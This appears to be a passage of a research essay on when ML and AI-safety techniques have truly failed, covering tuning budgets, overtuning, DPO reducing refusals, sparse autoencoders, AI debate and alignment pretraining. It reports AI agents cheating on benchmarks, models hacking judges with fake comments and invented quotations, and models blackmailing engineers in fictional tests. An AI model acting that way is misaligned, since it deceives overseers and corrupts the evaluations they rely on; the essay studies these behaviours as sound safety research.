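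Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many trials each gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a convolutional neural network on labelling the sentiment of film reviews. The network's best score was higher, 40.5% against 39.8%, but logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials. Logistic regression also trained in 1.6 seconds, compared with 39 for the network, so it would stay ahead for longer if the two were compared by computing time. Someone who tried each method five times could truthfully report that the network lost to logistic regression.

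Dodge and colleagues also show that if a method with few trials beats a method with many, giving the first one more trials won't reverse the result. But if the method with many trials wins, the cause may be the method, the extra trials or both. Even a comparison with equal numbers of trials can be unfair, since people may have spent years narrowing the search range for the familiar method.

The formula has a flaw that makes methods look worse than they are. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that it underestimates the expected best on average. The formula in effect draws from the finished runs with replacement, so it can pick the same run twice and waste a draw. Their corrected version never repeats a run. With $B$ runs in order from worst to best, it gives run $j$ the weight

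$$\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{B}{n}.$$

For the four scores above and $n=2$, this gives 53.3 instead of 52. The gap grows as $n$ approaches the number of runs and can reverse a ranking. In one simulation with 25 runs, the original formula ranked a simple network above a recurrent one for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the recurrent one was better.

Correcting the bias doesn't remove the noise. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared the same two kinds of network using two different samples of 25 trials. In one sample the recurrent network eventually overtakes the simple one, but in the other it never does. The curves alone don't show this uncertainty, so Lourie and colleagues put a confidence band around each one. They tentatively suggest claiming strong evidence only when the bands don't overlap for a good part of the curve. In their example, 48 trials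 of each of two language models were enough to meet that standard.

A band around the trials already made still leaves open whether the next fifty might do better. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, address this by using the shape of the scores near the best setting. Most smooth functions look like a bowl close to their lowest point. If the loss does too, and noise is small, the chance that a random trial comes within a shortfall $s$ of the best possible loss is proportional to

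$$s^{\gamma/2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. With $\gamma=2$, halving the acceptable shortfall doubles the number of trials needed, and with $\gamma=4$ it quadruples it. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models on each of three tasks and found that this pattern, with random noise added, held over a third to a half of the search space. By fitting it to the trials already made, a team can put a confidence interval on the best score that any setting could reach.

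For a negative result, an interval for the best achievable score is much more useful than the best score found. A team abandoning a method wants to show that no setting in the range it searched is likely to beat the baseline, and the interval can support that claim. But the interval covers only that range, and the estimate assumes that the range contains the optimum. A search for DPO's learning rate that began at 1e-5 could miss the best values and still produce a narrow interval around a poor score.

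### What 160,000 training runs show about budgets

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how much tuning is enough, though it didn't study language models. It compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded data. Like DPO, these algorithms train on a fixed dataset and collect no new data. The comparison used about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, covered 114 datasets, and took nearly a million GPU-hours.

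On tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a robot's joints, most of the improvement in an algorithm's best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team that stopped when its scores levelled off could therefore have a good model and still be wrong about which algorithm was best. In Atari games, where the player chooses from a few actions, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. So the number of trials a team needs depends on the field and on whether it wants a good model or a reliable ranking.

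Omi and colleagues also compared how much scores varied between settings and between random seeds. Scores varied more between settings in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset they examined. Researchers often repeat one setting with several seeds to see how much luck affects it, but five seeds at a bad learning rate don't show how well the algorithm would do at a better one. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so repeating seeds becomes a worthwhile use of training runs once the search has found good settings.

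These figures come from small networks for control tasks, where a group can run 200 trials. Few teams could run that many with a language model of 70 billion parameters, and the number needed might be quite different. The distinction between finding a good model and ranking the methods should still apply.

### How a useless method can appear to win

The search example assumed that a useless method always fails. In practice, one sometimes passes by luck, and this becomes more likely the more often a team tries. Suppose the window is still 21%, but any run outside it, or any run of a useless method, has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The starting belief that the method works is again 50%.

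| Trials | Chance that a useless method passes at least once | Belief after at least one pass | Belief after no passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 83% | 44% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% | 9% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% | under 0.01% |

If all 50 trials of a method fail, that is nearly conclusive evidence against it, but finding a setting that works in 50 trials is almost no evidence for it, because a useless method would usually produce one too. The team can fix this with little extra work by repeating the winning run with a new seed and fresh test questions. If a success found in ten trials passes again, belief that the method works rises from 70% to above 95%.

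The choice of benchmarks can also produce a lucky win. Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 20 datasets from their continuous-control results, about as many as earlier studies had used. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 25% of the sets of 10 and about 15% of the sets of 20. They then searched through 8,000 such sets and, for each of three algorithms, found some where it was clearly ahead. A researcher could unintentionally do the same by dropping benchmarks that seemed uninformative until the new method led.

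Tuning can even make a model worse while the team's own measurements improve. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) study searches that keep whichever setting has the lowest error on validation data. That error only estimates the true error, so a search may replace a good setting with a worse one that scored well by chance. They define overtuning as the true error of the current best-scoring setting minus the lowest true error among all settings that have held that position so far. To compare searches, they divide this by the largest reduction in true error, relative to the first setting, that any of those settings achieved.

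Suppose a team tries three settings, and each has a lower validation error than the one before. Their true errors are 20%, 16% and 19%, because the third setting's validation error was low by chance. Choosing the third setting loses 3 of the 4 percentage points the team had gained, a relative overtuning of 0.75. If the third setting's true error were 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the team would have done better not to tune.

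Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published searches on a range of machine-learning tasks. They left out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning gave almost no true improvement. About 60% of the rest showed no overtuning, and about 10% showed severe overtuning, ending with a setting worse than the first one tried or the default. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off. Overtuning was most common with small datasets and a single validation set, and averaging over several splits of the data reduced it. Much of the evidence comes from tables of data rather than text.

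Overtuning can produce a false failure as easily as a false success. A search may try a good setting and discard it, and the team then reports that the method did badly even after careful tuning. DPO is especially prone to this, since in Mahadik and colleagues' grid the setting with the lowest validation loss was on average no better than a middling one.

Cheap automation makes both problems more pressing. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents eight GPUs and 12 hours to improve on the best published model for each of 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent beat the published model on every benchmark, by between 1.1% and 64.4%, mostly through routine changes such as adjusting the learning rate or enlarging the network. Many published results evidently had room for such improvements, and lack of time is now a weaker excuse for rejecting a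 method without tuning it. But in a pilot with the benchmarks' original code, the agents cheated on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting scores only on a favourable part of the test set or by using test data to choose settings. Zhong and colleagues found no cheating once they kept the test data away from the agents and had a separate agent do the scoring.

### When "it was not tuned properly" stops being an excuse

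A method's defenders can blame any failure on the settings. Sometimes they are right, as the history of DPO shows, but their reply is convincing only if they say which settings would have worked. If they name a range before the next trial, the results can show whether they were wrong.

Defenders can also claim that the method works in a narrower range of settings. If it works in only a hundredth of the range instead of a fifth, ten random draws miss the working settings 90% of the time, so their failure means little. But a user would then need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of finding a setting that works. The method may work in principle and still be useless to anyone limited to ten runs. A failed trial can therefore refute "this works with little tuning" while providing almost no evidence against "this can work". The failures of 2023, if they happened as Lambert describes, counted against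 the broad reading of the DPO paper's remark about needing almost no tuning.

An uninformative failure should not change how likely we think a method is to work. Showing that nobody tested the method properly removes a reason to reject it but gives no reason to think it works.

### The methods nobody rescued

DPO, PPO and GRPO all succeeded after disappointing or quiet periods, but these cases alone don't show that a failed method usually needs better settings and more patience. Drawing that conclusion from them would be survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible.

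Suppose 100 new methods fail their first trials, but 10 of them would work with the right settings. Other teams later get five of those 10 to work, and historians write about those five. People rarely write about methods that could never have worked, so the 90 methods of that kind go unrecorded. The early failure was misleading in every case the historians describe, but in only 10% of all the cases.

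If the starting probability that a method works is 10% instead of 50%, five misses in the search example lower it to about 3%. If the search covered the wrong range, the probability stays at 10%, which may not justify a second attempt if each one takes weeks of GPU time. The five working methods that nobody rescued are also missing from histories of the field, so those histories can't show how many good ideas it has lost.

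A better estimate has to come from studies that choose their methods in advance and tune them all, whether or not anyone expects them to recover. Spangher and colleagues' search didn't rescue SLiC-HF. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had often come near the bottom in earlier comparisons, but tuning in Omi and colleagues' study moved it to around the middle on continuous tasks. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action cautiously, stayed last on those tasks after the same tuning. Two studies are too few to estimate how often tuning rescues a method, but they show that it rescues some and not others.

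### What a negative report has to state

Omi and colleagues set a good example of how to report a failure when they tested CQL. They suspected their own code first, so they adapted the original developers' program to their datasets and followed the developers' tuning advice where it existed. The adapted program performed about as well as their own tuned version. CQL also came third in the Atari games, so their system could get good results from it on at least some tasks. A simple programming mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the poor scores.

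Drug regulators ask for something similar. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that finding a new drug about as good as an old one doesn't show that the new drug works unless the trial could have told an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A trial can show this by including a treatment already known to work and a placebo, and finding that the known treatment does better. For a training method, the starting model serves as the placebo, and the known treatment is an established method run on the same model, data and tests. If the established method doesn't help either, the problem is probably in the model, data or tests. With Anthropic's dialogues, for instance, even well-run DPO barely improved Tülu 2's instruction-following, so a new method that failed on the same data might not be to blame. This check can reveal problems with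 the data, the tests and the shared code, but not with the new method's own settings.

A reader needs to know the bounds of the search for settings, the scale on which the team drew values, the number of trials and the rule for picking the winner. The team should also publish the scores of all the trials, so that others can draw the curve of expected best results, and say where the best trials fell in the search range. Omi and colleagues checked whether their top 10% of trials lay near the edges of the range more often than the rest, and found hardly any difference, which suggests that the range was wide enough. If the best trials cluster at the lowest learning rate, the range should have extended lower.

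Researchers who report a negative result also need to state how large an improvement they ruled out. Pawel and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter before the trial, and claiming no effect only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Rejecting a method requires only that the upper end of the interval fall below the smallest worthwhile gain. Li's finding that the variants of DPO were "not significantly better" doesn't meet this standard, because the scores varied too much between seeds to rule out a useful gain.

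Here is an invented example of a useful report from the summer of 2023. The team sampled ten learning rates between 1e-7 and 1e-3 and used DPO with each to train a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues. The best run, at 1.5e-6, won 51% of comparisons with the SFT model, with a margin of error of 3 points, and two new seeds gave the same result. Choosing the best of 16 answers with a reward model won 62% on the same test. A reader could have concluded that DPO adds little on this data, that the learning rate was probably not the cause, and that better preference pairs were the next thing to try.

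## Deciding whether a safety technique has failed

After reporting a negative result, a team still has to decide whether to keep working on the technique, set it aside for now or drop it. The right choice depends on why the technique failed. Someone may have run it badly, as people probably did when they used DPO at ordinary learning rates. It may have needed something that wasn't available yet, as GRPO needed strong base models. Or a run may be able to meet the technique's objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, and still produce a model nobody wants.

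| Cause of failure | Evidence for it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Badly run | Other settings work with the same model and data | Search a wider range of settings |
| Missing ingredient | Careful searches fail, but results improve with a better model, dataset or judge | Wait, and retest when the ingredient arrives |
| Permissive objective | Training meets its objective while behaviour gets worse, at many settings | Change the objective or restrict the data |

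To tell these causes apart, a team has to change one thing at a time. Ivison and colleagues kept DPO and the starting model fixed and changed only the preference data. Instruction-following barely improved with some datasets and improved a lot with others, which suggests a missing ingredient. If the loss falls while behaviour gets worse, the objective may be too permissive, but DPO runs with too high a learning rate can look the same. To confirm that the objective is at fault, someone has to show that the bad outcome persists at sensible settings or prove mathematically that the objective allows it. A technique can have more than one of these problems at once.

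### How DPO can make a model refuse less

DPO's loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

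Their simplest experiment used statements that a model had to agree or disagree with in one token. They trained each model with DPO on a single statement, with one token as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different statements.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
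|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |

The displacement was harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings, and often catastrophic when they had similar ones. The reason lies in how a model chooses a token. It computes a hidden vector $h$ and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. DPO pushes $h$ in the direction $W_c-W_r$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's, so each token's score changes in proportion to

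$$\langle W_z,\;W_c-W_r\rangle.$$

Here is an invented example with two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. Let "No" be (−1, 0), "Never" (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0). Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes $h$ towards (0.5, −1). The score of "Never" changes by −1.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. The two negative words have most of their meaning in common, so subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that has little to do with saying no. (Real training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which the example keeps fixed.)

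For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the answers are more similar and should predict more displacement. The group tested this by training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Sets with higher scores always showed more displacement, and in the lowest-scoring set the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

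Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training. The researchers were training only for refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

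The models were already fairly safe, and for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Most pairs therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" and "Never", and some of the probability that refusals lost went to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of compliant answers did similar damage.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. DPO on a separate set of human-labeled answers from a variety of models caused no displacement.

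This flaw is in the objective, so a better learning rate doesn't remove it. The mathematical analysis assumes infinitely small steps, so overshooting doesn't cause the decline, although a low learning rate does limit it in a short run. But the objective permits the bad outcome without requiring it, and training on pairs of clearly different answers avoids it. Developers have kept using DPO on that basis. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes aligning them with DPO and lists Llama 4 and Phi-4 among other models that used it.

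Zephyr, the first convincing use of DPO, provided evidence only about chat quality, because Tunstall and colleagues did not assess the model's safety. A model can improve on chat and academic tests while refusing fewer dangerous requests.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites each list $h$ as a much longer list $z$ made up mostly of zeros, then rebuilds $h$ from it. Training minimizes

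$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-(b+Dz)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\Omega(z)\big],$$

where $D$ and $b$ turn $z$ back into activations and $\Omega$ penalizes non-zero entries. The hope was that each entry, or latent, would correspond to one concept the model uses, so that researchers could see, for instance, whether it was being deceptive.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. They had reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with hard safety problems, they should already be useful on some practical task. So they tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks that the detector hadn't seen in training. They expected a detector that used only a few latents to avoid fitting coincidences in the training data and so work better on new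 jailbreaks.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using about 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents could fit the training data but lost accuracy on the new jailbreaks. The team suspected that their SAEs did poorly because they hadn't been trained on a chat model's replies. To rule out this flaw in the test, they trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones. Both helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

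Smith and colleagues based their decision on this test and on other groups' disappointing results in removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods matched SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how SAEs repeatedly seemed to help until the researchers found a strong baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the simpler methods, which makes their negative result more credible.

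The DeepMind post itself gives a reason to continue. Smith and colleagues write that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". Their SAEs might have missed important concepts, which better training could fix. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, so even a perfect SAE would do badly on this test. The team had also used SAEs to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions. Fixing this also improved the data for the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understated the value of SAEs.

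By 2026 the SAE training objective itself looked doubtful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 latents active at a time and 23.4% with 50. So poor recovery can also come from poor settings. In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so nobody can tune an SAE to recover them. Developers can only tune it to rebuild activations from few latents, and an SAE can do this well without finding the right concepts.

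SAEs remain in use for exploration. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses their latents to compare and audit models, and Google DeepMind later released a second collection of interpretability tools, Gemma Scope 2. The evidence counts fairly strongly against the original hope that SAEs would make models easy to read, but much less against using them to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. The DeepMind team's decision to lower the priority of the research but keep the tool fits this evidence.

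### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human decides who won. The judge only has to follow the dispute down to a point that a person can check, rather than solve the whole problem. In theory, this greatly widens the range of questions the judge can settle. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the 2018 result as showing that a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any question in PSPACE if both sides argued perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe many of them have no fast direct solution.

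The first tests of debate with text were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and others found that short debates between people did not help judges answer questions about a long passage. In 2023, Michael and others found that debates between skilled people did help, while debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. This suggests that the same kind of debate can work if the debaters are skilled enough. Khan and others got good results from language models in 2024, but their judges couldn't see the passage, so debate may have helped mainly by revealing quotations. A study led by Zachary Kenton the same year found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

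In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what debate needs in order to work. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. This condition was derived from the same five pairs, so it needs testing on new ones. If it holds, a developer can measure in advance whether debate is likely to help.

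*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, "Alice", solved mathematics problems and another, "Bob", criticized the solutions. A weaker, fixed model acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her. In the comparison run without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting fake comments from the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

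With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for training on the true answers. More usefully, accuracy with Bob stayed near its peak. Debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the true answers, so a developer couldn't have known when to stop the other run to keep its peak accuracy.

This success depended on the settings. In early experiments with no length limit on critiques, Bob exploited the judge's preference for long text and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words and cut the learning rate by three quarters. They think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" without such limits. A team that hadn't thought of a word limit could reasonably have reported that debate training doesn't work.

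The objective also has a weakness, because it rewards players for convincing the judge whether or not they are right. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply fixed much of this problem. Theorists worry about a related problem, obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. A 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate made progress on this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems, but only for questions whose answers meet a technical stability condition.

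Debate was originally meant to help human judges, and the evidence that it does is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. Guessing would give 50%, so the debates mostly corrected wrong beliefs and still left many people mistaken. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

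So anyone who abandoned debate after the 2022 and 2023 results would have stopped too early. But no one has yet shown that debate works in practice as convincingly as Zephyr did for DPO. Kenton and colleagues worked only with mathematics problems, and they say results may differ in subjects where answers are harder to check and persuasion could matter more.

### Human preferences during pretraining

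Developers usually correct a model's behaviour only after pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed starting during pretraining. The best method they tried was conditional training, in which an automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of the pretraining text and a tag marks it as good or bad. The model learns from both kinds, and the developer starts each text with the "good" tag when using it.

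"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tested conditional training on avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal data and following a style guide for Python code. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little or no loss of ability. It also reduced offensive text much more than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same kind of feedback. However, the models had only 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the tests used an automatic scorer in place of human preferences.

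No well-known negative result followed. In May 2023, Google reported adding toxicity tags to a small part of PaLM 2's pretraining data, but for nearly three years hardly anyone published tests of whether pretraining could shape the behaviour that alignment researchers worry about most, such as deception. A likely reason is that pretraining is far more expensive to repeat than DPO, which a developer can rerun in an afternoon. Good synthetic text, which later versions of the idea depend on, was also harder to produce in 2023.

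The idea has since returned in several forms. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) is the closest to Korbak and colleagues' method, since it inserts a special warning token into unsafe passages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20,000 GPU-hours for each, and asked them to choose between two actions in risky situations. Adding the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while filtering out discussion of AI reduced it only to 31%. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, models trained without the documents made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained with them.

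Large companies adopted the approach within months, usually as midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that is much cheaper to repeat than pretraining. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project connected with Anthropic, found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used related methods on Claude after earlier versions had blackmailed engineers in tests with fictional scenarios. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether Tice and colleagues' result holds in other settings. The benefit was clearer in conversation than in tests of scheming by AI agents.

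Researchers disagree about when to add the values. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from the last 10% of training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short moral reflections to about 10% of documents. They found that adding the reflections late protected well against jailbreaks, but choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas improved only when the reflections were added from the start. The advantage of starting early on those dilemmas grew from about 4 points in their smaller experiment to 19 in their larger one, and it depended on fine-tuning that matched the reflections. If the values must be added from the start, few groups outside the large companies can afford the method.

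The most serious negative evidence came in September. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of fair rules, even at the expense of profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit recommended the same ship. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the main model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The model trained with those replacements could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as readily as the main model did.

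This result matters even if the model drew a reasonable lesson from those 164 examples because no others showed which motive should win. Real fine-tuning data probably contains some examples that reward the wrong motive, and the method was meant to make models robust to such gaps. Baines and colleagues also found that the documents worked less well when reinforcement learning replaced SFT. They caution that companies may do midtraining differently in private.

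The revival supports the idea that pretraining can shape a model's values. It is weaker evidence for conditional training, which sorts existing text, because most of the newer methods add text written for the purpose. It also doesn't settle whether the effects last, as they would need to for the method to be valuable for safety.

### Patience and early stopping

Researchers have reason to be patient, because a good technique can be worth far more than the few extra runs needed to find it. DPO needed a smaller learning rate than most people were using, and debate needed more capable debaters. Researchers would have lost both if they had taken the first disappointing results as final. Other developers are also improving base models and synthetic data anyway, so some of the missing ingredients arrive without any effort from the people who need them.

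But people who keep working on a failing technique can't work on anything else. Suppose a second attempt takes one researcher four weeks and succeeds for one technique in thirty. Each success then takes about 120 weeks of work, which may be worthwhile for a major safety technique but not for a twentieth variant of DPO. Smith and colleagues suspected that their field had put too much effort into SAEs. The comparison that disappointed them also showed that linear probes were accurate enough, and needed little enough compute, to help monitor models. They might have overlooked this if they had kept improving SAEs. Each further attempt also makes it more likely that a useless technique will pass by luck.

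The cause of failure helps decide between these policies. If a technique was badly run, the team should try one properly designed search before dropping it, since that takes few resources. If an ingredient is missing, more tuning now is mostly wasted, but the team can write down what would justify another attempt. For debate, that could be a critic that beats the judge at spotting wrong answers. Smith and colleagues did something like this when they said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the core problems. Their detection task could also be used to test later versions.

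Waiting is more dangerous when the objective permits the bad outcome. A stronger model is usually better at whatever training rewards, including fooling a judge, so the problem can get worse as models improve. In this case, researchers should change the objective, or find data that avoids the problem, before scaling up further. But teams often have to decide what to do before they know why a technique is failing, as the DeepMind team did with SAEs. If they stop most of the work but keep the code and tests usable, they lose little should the technique later turn out to be good.

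### Techniques that work only at the right settings

Some safety techniques may work only within a narrow range of settings. How acceptable that is depends largely on whether developers can tell when the technique has stopped working. Doctors prescribe lithium even though the effective dose is close to a toxic one, because a blood test shows how much the patient has absorbed. A developer who tunes DPO for chat has a similar check, since poor answers are easy to notice.

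Safety failures are often harder to see. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the loss fell as expected while the models became less safe, and only a count of refusals revealed the problem. Baines and colleagues' altered model would have given acceptable answers to questions about its values. If a technique can fail unnoticed, even a small chance of choosing the wrong settings is a serious defect, however well the technique works at the right ones.

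Having to retune for each new model makes this worse. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO settings that suited one size of Qwen3 could be nearly the worst for another. If a technique has five sensitive settings, and each has an independent 90% chance of still suiting the next model, all five will suit it only 59% of the time. The developer can search for new settings, but then needs a separate safety test for the final check.

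Rejecting every sensitive technique would be too strict, since ordinary RLHF is also sensitive to its settings and few people would prefer models without it. It also matters when the sensitivity appears. Debate's word limit affects a training run that the developer controls and can test before release. The effect of midtraining can disappear during later fine-tuning, which another team or a customer may carry out without knowing what the earlier stage was for. A technique whose sensitivity the developer can test before release can be a reasonable part of a safety plan, while one that later training can easily undo needs a fresh check after every change to the model. Neither should be the only protection against a serious harm.

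Developers could better judge whether a technique has failed if researchers reported the range of settings in which it works as well as the best result. Razin and colleagues reported that their remedy worked when they kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, and that it still worked at 15%. When they kept more, refusal rates fell again, so a developer who discarded only half of the data would have ended up with a less safe model than before.
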